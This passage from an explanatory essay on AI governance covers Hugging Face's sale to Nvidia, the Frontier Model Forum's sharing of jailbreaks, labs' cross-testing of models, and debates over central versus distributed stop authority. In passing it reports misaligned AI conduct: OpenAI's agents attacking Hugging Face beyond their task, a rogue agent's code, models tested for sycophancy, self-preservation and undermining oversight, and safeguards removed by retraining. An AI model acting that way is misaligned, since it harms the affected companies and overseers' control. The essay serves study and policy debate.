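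This count probably understates how many people worked together, because Osborne and colleagues included only those who had saved a change to a model's page on the Hugging Face Hub. By this measure, BLOOM had more contributors than any other model, with 18, but Akiki and colleagues traced 365 people who had contributed to the published work of BigScience, the project that produced BLOOM. The count misses most of the work done before a model is uploaded, so a model trained by a hundred employees and published through one account looks the same as a hobbyist's. Osborne and colleagues acknowledge that the count can also overstate collaboration, since two people who change the same page may never have dealt with each other.

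About 1% of the models accounted for 99% of downloads, so a group could have covered nearly all downloads by safety-testing only the 3,500 most popular models. It could still have missed a dangerous model with few users.

By September 2026, the Hub had grown to more than 3 million models and over 18 million users, according to Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. These totals don't show whether downloads became more or less concentrated as the platform grew.

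### Nvidia buys Hugging Face

Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, gave those figures on 3 September when he announced that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Attack of the Fanboy's *Nvidia Spends $13 Billion to Buy AI Model Development Platform* reports that the sale is expected to close in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve.

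Hugging Face was already a private company, so users never controlled the Hub, but Nvidia's acquisition gives it an owner with different interests. Nvidia sells the hardware on which many of the Hub's models run and has published more than 500 models there, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion* notes. Once Hugging Face's staff join Nvidia, Nvidia's management will have the final say over which models the Hub hosts, promotes and takes down, including models from competitors.

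Huang promises that the Hub will stay open to every model builder and will not require Nvidia hardware. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep this promise, because popular open models create demand for chips. But an owner's promise is weaker than an arrangement that prevents the owner from acting alone. Meta gave up sole control of PyTorch when it transferred the project to a foundation, while Hugging Face is moving toward control by a single owner.

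Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, reportedly approached Nvidia first about a sale because he thought open-source AI needed more resources, and he may be right. He had seemed unlikely to sell. Lilly (2026) recalls in *It's Official* that Delangue turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before, and that he has called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI. Huang says Nvidia can help improve the platform's reliability, safety and model evaluation, which would matter on a site where most models have attracted no discussion.

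### After the copies are out

If a popular open-weight model turns out to give useful help with a serious crime, the developer can't switch it off as it could a model on its own servers. It can, however, publish a corrected version and ask people to use that.

Fixing flaws after release works fairly well for ordinary software. A flaw in PyTorch, for example, mostly endangers the people who use PyTorch, so they want the fix. With an open-weight model, the most concerning users are those who want to exploit the flaw. They can keep the old version, and if the developer trained the model to refuse harmful requests, they can often retrain it to comply.

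The developer can also delete the model from the Hub, or Hugging Face can remove it. This stops new downloads from the best-known source and may put off casual users, but it doesn't remove copies on other sites or people's own machines, or altered versions published under another name. Open models have tended to trail the best closed ones, so a developer may get some warning of a danger before releasing the parameters.

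Responsibility for the harm is also hard to assign. A company such as Meta is easy to identify and contact, but common open-source licences disclaim liability. Someone who removed a model's safeguards may be more to blame, but could be anonymous. Licences can forbid harmful uses, as BLOOM's does, but somebody has to enforce them. Osborne and colleagues found that 65% of the models on the Hub had no licence.

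BigScience never became a legal entity, partly because setting one up would have taken too long and partly because staying informal let employees of large companies join without formal approval from their managers. Its volunteers have long since returned to their other work. Anyone with a complaint about its model BLOOM today would probably start with Hugging Face, which hosts the model and may soon belong to Nvidia.

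## How labs share information and set rules together

A prompt that gets past the safeguards on one company's model often works on its rivals' models too. The company that finds the prompt has commercial reasons not to tell its competitors, even though they need to know. The Frontier Model Forum is the main channel the large labs have built for such warnings.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. These six were still the only members in May 2026, which left out xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. According to Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group*, the founders wanted members that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and will contribute to joint projects. The founders also defined "frontier model", which largely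 determined who could join. A volunteer collective such as EleutherAI would struggle to qualify.

Member companies fund the Frontier Model Forum through their fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees it. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, and his small staff can bring the companies' experts together and suggest good practice, but they can't order a member such as Google to delay a model.

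The office is useful partly because it saves agreements. Suppose five labs all want to exchange safety information. If each pair negotiates its own contract, with its own terms on secrecy and competition law, they need 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 contracts. If each lab signs with a central hub instead, they need five. For six labs the numbers are 15 and six, and a seventh lab would need six new contracts without a hub but only one with it. (The Forum's members in fact signed one joint agreement, which saves even more paperwork but means that all of them must accept the same terms.)

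The drawback is that the labs all depend on the hub. If it stops working, they all lose touch at once, whereas a falling-out between two labs breaks only one connection. Whoever runs the hub may also be able to decide what gets passed on and to whom. If the hub stores its members' reports, a thief could steal ways to defeat the safeguards on the world's strongest models from one place instead of from six companies separately. Labs can reduce these risks by also keeping some direct contacts.

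### The 2025 agreement

The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working out with its members' experts and lawyers what they could safely share. Its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, from March 2025, describes the resulting voluntary agreement, which covers three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as poisoned training data or jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse). Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and members can share who is behind them and how they work. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as designing biological weapons, hacking, or acting without human direction.

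The agreement also restricts how a company may use what it learns. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. For instance, a member could use a rival's jailbreak to test its own model or to generate training examples that close a known gap.

This rule is probably easiest to follow for jailbreaks. It is harder to follow for capabilities of concern, because a report that a rival's model can now plan a complicated cyberattack also shows how far ahead the rival is. A researcher who reads the report for safety reasons can't forget it when her team next discusses what to build. A lab that expects this may well describe its capabilities vaguely or report them late.

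The Forum's public documents don't describe every step of how members share information, but the outline is fairly clear. For example, a tester at Anthropic might find a prompt that gets several companies' models to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The agreement is voluntary, so Anthropic would first decide whether to share the prompt. If the finding fit one of the three categories, Anthropic could send it through the Forum's confidential channel, and safety staff at the other companies could test the prompt on their own models and fix any failures. The Forum had already tried something similar with material that members were publishing. It helped notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on malicious users.

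Outsiders don't know whether every report goes to all six companies, how long sharing takes, or whether the Forum's staff read and sort the reports first. They also don't know who receives the reports inside each company. An engineer who maintains the safeguards could fix a jailbreak without telling anyone. A report about a dangerous capability might matter more to the people deciding on an upcoming release, but the public account doesn't show that it reaches them.

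### What the sharing has achieved

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks and details of security flaws. The Forum had also used the material to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. By May, the Forum was crediting the first year of sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

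Outsiders can't check whether all of this is true, because the Forum hasn't said how many items passed between the companies, who sent them, how quickly they arrived or which safeguards changed as a result. They can't tell a company that contributed one outdated jailbreak from one that contributed hundreds. Each member also has some reason to hold back, because it benefits from the others' reports whether or not it sends any itself.

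The details have to stay secret, but the Forum could publish the number of items labs share each year and the typical delay between discovery and sharing without revealing any prompts. Those figures would at least show whether labs use the channel much.

In April 2026, news reports described labs also using this kind of cooperation to counter distillation by rivals. A company copying a model this way has to send it a very large number of questions, often through many accounts. If one lab blocks those accounts, the company can move to another lab, so it helps the labs to tell each other what the traffic looks like.

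There is a safety argument for this, since a copy may inherit much of the original's ability without its safeguards. The labs also have a commercial motive, because they are protecting their products from competitors outside the group. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether they would share information that embarrasses them. Copying hurts all of the labs, whereas a lab that admits to a serious failure mostly helps its rivals.

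### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Forum wants people to stop treating information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as the same thing. For example, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's work to contain them and limit the damage was incident response. Incident reporting would be a formal notice to a government authority, required if an event is serious enough to meet a legal definition. If OpenAI told Anthropic and Google how the agents had carried out the attack, so that those labs could check their own test environments for the same weakness, that would be information sharing.

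Information sharing can happen before anything has gone wrong, and information flows in several directions. Reporting follows a defined event, and information flows mostly from the company to the authority. Response must be immediate, and the affected company usually leads it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends building the capacity to respond alongside any duty to report, because an authority that receives a report may have nobody available to act on it.

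The Forum also warns against requiring companies to report whatever they share with each other. If OpenAI had to notify a regulator every time it told Google about a near miss, it might well stop telling Google. Broad reporting rules could also overwhelm officials with trivial cases, and a very short deadline could force a company to explain an incident before it knows the cause.

These worries are reasonable, but they are also convenient for the companies that fund the Forum. If a company shares a near miss only with its competitors, the public and the government may never hear about it. The Forum also wants the companies that would have to report incidents to help define them. Those companies know the systems best, but they gain from a narrow definition. The deadline problem, at least, is simple to fix by asking for a brief first notice and a fuller report later.

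### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Labs can also learn about a rival's models by testing them. In mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models. Each lab relaxed some of its usual outer safeguards for the other, so that the tests would show more of the models' own behaviour. They published their results in August 2025.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, mostly in simulated situations that gave them the chance to misbehave. It looked at whether the models would help with harmful requests, flatter users, try to preserve themselves or undermine human oversight. It found that o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own Claude models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with misuse. Every model except o3, including Anthropic's own, was sycophantic to some degree, going along with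 users when it should have disagreed.

In OpenAI's tests, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following the developer's instructions when a user's conflicted with them, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy without internet access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, so they gave few wrong answers. OpenAI's models answered more questions and made more mistakes. Which behaviour is better depends on the user. A doctor, for example, would probably prefer the refusals.

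A lab usually knows its own tests well and may have used similar ones while developing its models, so these comparisons could favour the models of the lab that wrote the tests. This makes o3's good performance on Anthropic's tests more convincing. The tests also show that direct competitors can examine each other's work and publish unflattering results about themselves.

However, both companies tested models that any customer could already use, so neither had to reveal an unreleased product. The results were also already dated when they were published, because OpenAI had launched GPT-5 about three weeks earlier and Anthropic had not tested it. Tests by a rival would be much more useful before a release, but the rival would then learn what was coming.

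### Four companies and one outside group

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, offers a way round this. Four companies gave it non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Like the Forum, METR acted as a hub, but the companies sent their information to METR rather than to each other, so each had to trust only METR with its secrets.

An outside group like METR can compare the companies. If all four had the same gap in how they monitor their AI agents, for example, each might think the problem was its own, while METR could see that they shared it. METR can also publish a conclusion without the confidential facts behind it, though readers then have to trust its judgement. It also depends on the companies agreeing to take part again, which puts it in a weaker position than an inspector who doesn't need permission.

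### Three proposals and a staff letter

These arrangements all help labs learn, but don't oblige them to act on what they learn. In the summer of 2026, several people in the industry began to argue for stronger arrangements.

In July, a staff letter called *Pacing the Frontier* raised the issue of how fast AI was being developed. Its signatories disagreed with one another, and the labs' staff still disagree about how far to go. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reposted Axios column, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed by late November that their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, but only some of them wanted to stop training new models altogether.

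The heads of the labs also had different plans, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares three. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a model's release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, favoured an American-led international forum, similar to the UN's nuclear agency, that would certify countries and companies. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that the industry would pay for and the government would oversee, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers. The body's reviews of new models would be voluntary at first and might later become a condition of selling them.

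Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported on 20 July that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with input from industry. The White House drafted an executive order, but the draft didn't win enough support within the administration.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on 12 September for labs to improve their models more slowly. He had long hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. He now thought that investing in safety alone was not enough, because models' abilities had been advancing very fast since about the summer and the work on risks needed time to keep up.

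NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei gave two reasons for his plan. AI systems were starting to help build their successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a group of agents could go far beyond its task. He proposed three steps. Labs should admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries should agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked growth in capability, and governments should grant them narrow exemptions from competition law if necessary. Governments should then seek wider agreements, particularly with China, that allow for the possibility of secret cheating.

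He preferred checkpoints to an open-ended pause. When a model reached a defined level of ability, its developer would have to produce evidence of specific safety properties before developing it further or releasing it. The companies would use the extra time to improve their monitoring and test environments, train models to behave better, study what happens inside them, and devise tests that a clever model can't evade.

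Anthropic immediately committed to the first step only. This makes sense, because a lab can let in evaluators without falling behind, but slowing down alone may give the lead to a less careful lab. Ya Libnan reports that Anthropic later delayed one stage of training its next model by six weeks. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the general direction, which was easy because Amodei had not yet asked them to agree to a particular threshold or date.

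Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to Amodei and the AI industry being the ones to manage it. Anthropic was then ahead of OpenAI and preparing to go public, and a rule that slowed every lab equally could help the leader stay ahead. Amodei's interest in the outcome is a good reason not to let Anthropic choose the thresholds, though it doesn't show that he is wrong about the danger.

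### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been discussing a standards body before Amodei published his essay, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on one, and that the idea came from Hassabis's proposal. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described the plan on 24 September. The companies hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and would do so without government oversight.

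Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies originally wanted the government involved. The White House instead told them to agree on standards among themselves first, according to 李's Chinese summary of the reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. 李 writes that SAFA would support third-party testing of models before release, set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, specify what the labs must do to honour their existing voluntary promises, and accredit independent auditors.

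The third job could be valuable because labs' safety frameworks are full of vague phrases such as "as appropriate", and a common standard might force labs to be more specific. But the central point of Amodei's essay was to limit how fast labs improve their models, and none of the four jobs would let SAFA do that.

The companies hadn't decided whether SAFA would test models itself or leave that to others. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members of the working group doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complicated models. The companies also hadn't decided who would have to join. SAFA would set the criteria for which models need assessment. The planners expected Meta and many developers of open models to fall outside the first round, though they could come under the standards later if their models became capable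 enough.

The field is small, so advisers' roles can overlap. 李 lists Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and Paul Christiano as possible scientific advisers to SAFA, though the companies had not yet approached everyone on their list. Christiano already sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the government's testing centre. He may be an excellent choice on technical grounds, but if he took the post he would have a role in three bodies that are supposed to check the labs or one another. A similar problem would arise if SAFA accredited METR as an auditor while Barnes advised SAFA.

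Enforcement is the largest gap. FINRA can punish brokers because American law requires most of them to belong to it and a federal agency supervises it. SAFA would have neither compulsory membership nor a federal supervisor, and Stan notes that its planners have not said what enforcement powers it would have. Unless they give it some, a lab that fails a test could dispute the result, ignore it or leave.

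Several companies that would not be founding members dislike the plan. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts the need for guardrails but disputes who should write them. If SAFA's tests were expensive, the three founders could afford them more easily than a smaller competitor could. The planners would leave most open models out at first, which weakens this objection for now, but SAFA would then not cover models that nobody can withdraw after release.

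Mark Zuckerberg went further and reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). He believes each company should take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Meta still belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, where a company can share jailbreaks with its rivals without letting them set its rules.

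In the reporting that 李 summarises, someone who had worked with the Forum made the more general criticism that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. SAFA's three founders also helped to found the Forum, so SAFA would be at least their second such organisation.

### Whether SAFA has started

SAFA had probably not launched by early December 2026. One news aggregator claimed that it formally launched in October, but neither the three companies nor a major news outlet has confirmed this. On 2 December, Ya Libnan reviewed events since Amodei's first essay and mentioned the voluntary accord that several companies had signed at the White House, but no new standards body. The founders might have registered SAFA quietly, though they would have little reason to hide a body meant to reassure the public.

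Meanwhile, ten AI companies and six governments signed a declaration in Paris in November. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere signed, and that Google and Meta did not. Cohere, which had objected to SAFA, joined an agreement it had a say in, while one of SAFA's three planners stayed out. It is unclear how this declaration will be enforced either.

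Amodei seems to have lost some faith in voluntary coordination. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases. Ya Libnan quotes his explanation that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

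## The case for one chain of command

Nobody can recall a model's parameters once they are public, or undo a break-in by a lab's AI agents. A committee that waits for its next scheduled meeting would act too late to prevent either. Someone therefore needs stop authority, which is the power to halt a training run, a release or a running system, not just to recommend halting it.

Supporters of a single chain of command add that when people share responsibility, each can assume that someone else will act. For example, three teams might receive the same safety report. Each reads the chapter on its own subject and assumes that another team has checked whether the tests used the final version of the model. One named person who has to sign off on the whole report has a strong reason to ask whether anyone checked.

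Secrets are also easier to keep when few people know them. If each person who knows how to defeat a safeguard has an independent 1% chance of leaking the method in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is about 18% with 20 people (1 − 0.99²⁰) and 87% with 200.

These considerations don't all favour giving authority to the same person. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranked sailor can abort a landing, because there is no time to ask anyone. But Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the sailor can only abort. A lab could likewise let many people stop a release and very few restart it. The need for speed is therefore a reason to give stop authority to people close to the problem. The case for putting power at the top rests more on the need for someone to decide afterwards what else to shut down, whom to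 tell and when to resume.

### Which problems should go to the top

A head of safety can't look at everything. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) offers an account of what she should see. In its model, learning to solve problems takes effort, so teaching everyone everything would be wasteful. Workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to specialists, who pass the hardest ones further up. This arrangement is useful when it is hard to find out who knows the answer. If workers always knew which expert to ask, they could go straight to that expert and the layers would be unnecessary.

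For example, a lab might run 1,000 tests on a new model each week and score each result from 0 to 100 for danger. Testers handle anything below 60 themselves, using written rules. If 4% of the results reach 60 and each takes an hour to review, the 40 cases are a full week's work for one specialist. The specialist settles 36 of them and sends four to the head of safety, who spends half a day on each, or two days in total. If the head of safety instead reviewed all 1,000 results for five minutes each, it would take 83 hours.

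If the lab lowered the threshold to 50, perhaps 120 results would cross it, and the lab would need three specialists. If the lab keeps it at 60, no one senior sees a 55. That is fine when a 55 is harmless, but six testers might each get a 55 because of the same hidden weakness, and none of them would have a reason to report it. Workers in Garicano's model know when they have failed to solve a problem, whereas a tester can file a dangerous result as routine without noticing.

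The model also explains why hard questions should go to specialists, but not why the specialists should be able to give orders rather than just advise.

### Central control and local discretion

In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article that restates his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, Perrow argues that tightly coupled systems, such as dams, need central command. Processes in these systems run fast and in a fixed order, with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. His reasons are that there is no time to confer and that only those at the top have a complete view.

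Other systems are complex, meaning their parts affect one another in ways the designers didn't foresee. Perrow's example is a university, which is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can replace an absent teacher. The people close to the work in a complex system need discretion, because only they can make sense of an unexpected combination of small failures.

A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island in 1979, four faults that the staff could easily have handled separately happened at once. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and over half the core melted. Someone who arrived about two hours in had the insight that saved the rest of the core. Perrow concludes that such a plant needs central control and local discretion at the same time, and that providing both is difficult and perhaps impossible. He found that risky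 systems mostly erred towards centralisation, though he grants that immediate central responses had advantages.

Dulac and colleagues find him too pessimistic, because engineers can often loosen the coupling. Air traffic controllers, for instance, keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. But where the coupling stays tight, they warn, people who act alone can cause accidents. Before the ferry accident at Zeebrugge in 1987, different people made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable without knowing how those decisions affected each other. Each decision may have been sensible on its own. The accident is better evidence for a single chain of command than most emergencies are, because nobody could see how all the decisions fitted together.

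Frontier AI is probably complex in Perrow's sense, since developers can't predict everything a model will do. How tightly coupled it is depends on the activity. OpenAI could pause some of its training for two weeks in August 2026 without endangering anyone, whereas agents breaking into another company's servers leave little room for delay. By Perrow's reasoning, a lab would want central command during a live incident and more local discretion in testing. It could also loosen the coupling, for instance by releasing a new model to a few customers first.

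### What the Columbia investigators wanted

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance issue. When engineers asked for pictures that might have shown the damage, managers refused, and the engineers had to prove without them that the shuttle was in danger.

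The shuttle programme's manager had to balance cost, schedule and safety. His programme also "bought" safety services from NASA's safety offices, so the safety staff's jobs depended on the people they were checking. NASA could issue a waiver to let the shuttle fly with a known problem. The shuttle had 4,222 listed hazards that could destroy it and its crew, and 3,233 of them (77%) had waivers. More than a third of these waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

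These problems were already known. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority. NASA created the office but didn't give it that authority, and the programmes kept paying for much of the safety work. A government review criticised this funding in 1990, and in 1999 a team set up by NASA found that the safety organisation was still not independent enough.

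The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended creating a Technical Engineering Authority. Stephen Turcotte, a board member, stated the principle in a news report by Warwick: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The authority would write the technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch, and it alone could grant waivers. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

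This argument supports concentrated authority only over technical standards. The investigators wanted to take that authority away from the programme manager, leaving NASA with two lines of command that met near the top. A lab that copied this structure would give control of its danger thresholds to someone with no responsibility for launch dates, and only that person could grant exceptions.

Two of the investigators' models came from the US Navy. One was its reactor programme, which had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The other was SUBSAFE, a submarine safety programme started after the Navy lost the USS Thresher in 1963. Both separate technical authority from programme management. Their records are impressive, but the investigators chose organisations that had succeeded, so we can't tell from the comparison how often similar structures fail. Dulac and colleagues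 also note that in peacetime the Navy can keep an unsafe submarine in port. An AI lab that delays releasing an unsafe model, however, may lose customers to a rival.

### Filtered reports and a second line to the board

The main objection to concentrated authority is that people at the top make decisions from reports that others have shortened. Columbia is an example of this too. The engineers' first damage briefing took 40 minutes, but it was a three-minute item by the time it reached the team managing the mission. One slide had a reassuring title about "conservatism", while the fact that the debris was far outside the range of the test data appeared at the bottom. By one estimate, the debris was 640 times larger than the pieces behind the damage model (400 times, according to later analysis). A senior manager could easily have read the slide without realising that lives were at stake.

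Defenders of hierarchy answer that the person at the top can keep the authority but needs a second source of information. The Navy's reactor programme has several routes for reporting problems, and it requires formal written reports, whereas NASA often accepted slides. The Navy programme's leaders ask for minority opinions, and if nobody offers one, managers have to do the critical examination themselves.

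Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes that AI companies have auditors who assure the board that the company's risk management works. An auditor would check that the testers had run every test the company's rules require, on the version about to be released, and that the summary for the board included any awkward results. She wouldn't herself test whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed would have to create this function from scratch.

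Schuett admits that audits slow things down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on people who can recognise bad practices. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers practical choices, such as how much technical information auditors need and how often they should audit. Companies must also balance secrecy against independence when they choose between their own staff and outsiders. Frequency may be especially awkward, since a lab could release several models between annual audits. Internal auditors can warn the board but can't stop a launch themselves.

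Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, argues that board oversight isn't enough, and that a board also needs independent safety teams within the company. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, but within days he was chief executive again and the board was being replaced. Caputo's model is the Federal Reserve, whose leaders serve staggered 14-year terms, can be removed only for cause, and don't rely on Congress for money. A lab could give its board the power to approve appointments to the safety teams, protect their members from dismissal, and set aside funds for them that don't depend on the company's growth. OpenAI's advisory group, whose members are appointed for one year, falls far short of this.

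However, extra reporting lines can have little effect in practice. NASA told the investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble, and it had an anonymous reporting system. But shuttle staff seldom filed hazard reports, and managers sometimes disregarded safety time-outs.

### Merging the labs' work into one project

Even if every lab had a perfect chain of command, no lab could stop the others. Some people therefore propose merging the western labs' most advanced work into one project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) sets out the arguments on both sides.

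A project with no western competitor would have less reason to neglect safety to finish first. Pooling the labs' computing power might lengthen America's lead over China, which would give the project time to slow down when it mattered most. Security might also improve, because the project would have fewer systems to defend, more money to defend them and access to the government's best protection.

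The number of projects may matter too. As with the independent fishery authorities, more projects mean a higher chance that at least one fails, and a single uncontrollable AI might harm everyone. A merger would reduce that risk if the merged project were at least as careful as the separate ones.

Forethought, a research organisation, agrees that a merger would probably reduce racing among western companies, but doubts that the benefits would be large. Teams within the project could still race one another, and competition sometimes helps safety, because companies scrutinise their rivals' systems. China might respond by merging its own projects and speeding up. Thieves would have a stronger motive to attack a single project, and a large enough project could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate labs had.

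Forethought's biggest worry is that a merger would concentrate power. The merged project would be close to the US government, and fewer independent experts would be able to expose misconduct. In the worst case, a small group could use the project to seize permanent control. The founders could write checks and balances into its rules, but a very powerful project might ignore them. Forethought's best guess is that centralising would be "probably net bad", though it stresses how uncertain this is. It thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

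Some of this reasoning looks weaker than it did in 2024. Forethought considered it "pretty feasible" to regulate the harmful effects of racing, and expected that competition on safety would offset some of them. By September 2026, Amodei had concluded that competing on safety wasn't enough, and the White House's draft order on AI oversight had stalled. But a government that can't regulate several labs may not be much better at running one, and Forethought notes that good versions of both arrangements depend on a competent government.

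Whether to prefer a merger also depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. The authors put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its developers didn't intend) at under 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% could accept their whole analysis and still prefer a merger, if they thought it would make such a catastrophe much less likely.

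Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a self-described work in progress, explores the idea of several governments running the project together. Joint control would make it harder for one country to misuse the project. But unless the governments gave a single director the power to stop it, they would all have to agree to do so. That could cause delay, and the need to stop quickly was the first reason given for one chain of command.

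Filtered reports would be harder to correct in a merged project, whoever ran it. Today, a director who doubts her lab's account of a danger can check what rival labs have found in similar models. In a merged project, the testers, auditors and managers would all work for the same organisation, and no one outside it would have a comparable model to test.

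## The case for distributed authority

Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that a central board would plan an economy badly, however clever its members were. A board can gather experts who know the general rules of science and engineering, but many decisions depend on knowing the circumstances of a particular time and place. For example, a shipper makes his living by knowing which boats are about to sail half-empty. He can't easily pass this knowledge on to a central board, because it soon goes out of date and because the statistics a board would use lump together things whose differences may matter. Hayek concluded that if the main problem is adapting quickly to local changes, the people who know the local circumstances should make the decisions.

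The same thing can happen in an AI lab. Suppose a lab's executives read that 2% of attempts to get past a safeguard succeed. The tester who ran the attempts knows that nearly all the successes came from one trick, which takes five minutes to learn and works every time. The figure is accurate, but it leads the executives to underestimate the danger. By the time they ask the tester about the figure, engineers may have blocked that trick and the tester may have found another.

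But Hayek thought that people with local knowledge also need to know how their choices affect everyone else, and that they learn this from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and buyers all over the world use less of it without needing to know why. Safety has nothing like a price. A team that sees its model do something alarming gets no signal that three other labs have seen the same thing, and a lab that releases a dangerous model bears only a small part of the harm. Hayek's argument is therefore a good reason to let a tester halt a test, but a much weaker reason to let each lab decide how much risk to impose on the public.

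### Many examiners and no single controller

In the late 1990s, the open-source programmer Eric Raymond argued for spreading the work of review, because if enough people look at a program, almost any bug will be obvious to one of them. If each examiner has a 20% chance of finding a particular flaw, ten who work independently have an 89% chance that at least one finds it (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But if all ten run the same public set of tests, they will mostly miss the same things, and their joint chance stays close to 20%. Three people using different methods would have a 49% chance. Spreading the work also helps only if people do examine it. Strangers caught both the xz backdoor and the rogue agent's code in myNetwork, but most models on the Hugging Face Hub have never received a comment.

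Some people in AI also worry about what a single controller might do. In a 2024 letter defending Meta's open models, Mark Zuckerberg argued that openness would stop power from concentrating in a few companies, and that large institutions with good AI could hold smaller bad actors in check. He also had a commercial motive, since Meta gave its models away while its rivals sold theirs. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in 2023 for favouring technologies that make defence easier than attack, because they protect people without putting anyone in charge of everyone else. On this view, a single controller is dangerous even if the first person in charge is careful, because a successor may not be, and by then nobody else can object effectively.

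The case for distributed authority depends largely on whether defenders can keep up with attackers. If thousands of companies have AI that finds flaws in their software, they can fix many of those flaws before criminals find them. With an engineered virus, one attacker might succeed despite thousands of careful defenders. Someone who mainly fears that kind of attack could accept everything Zuckerberg and Buterin say about power and still want very few people to have the most capable models.

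### Circles and wheels

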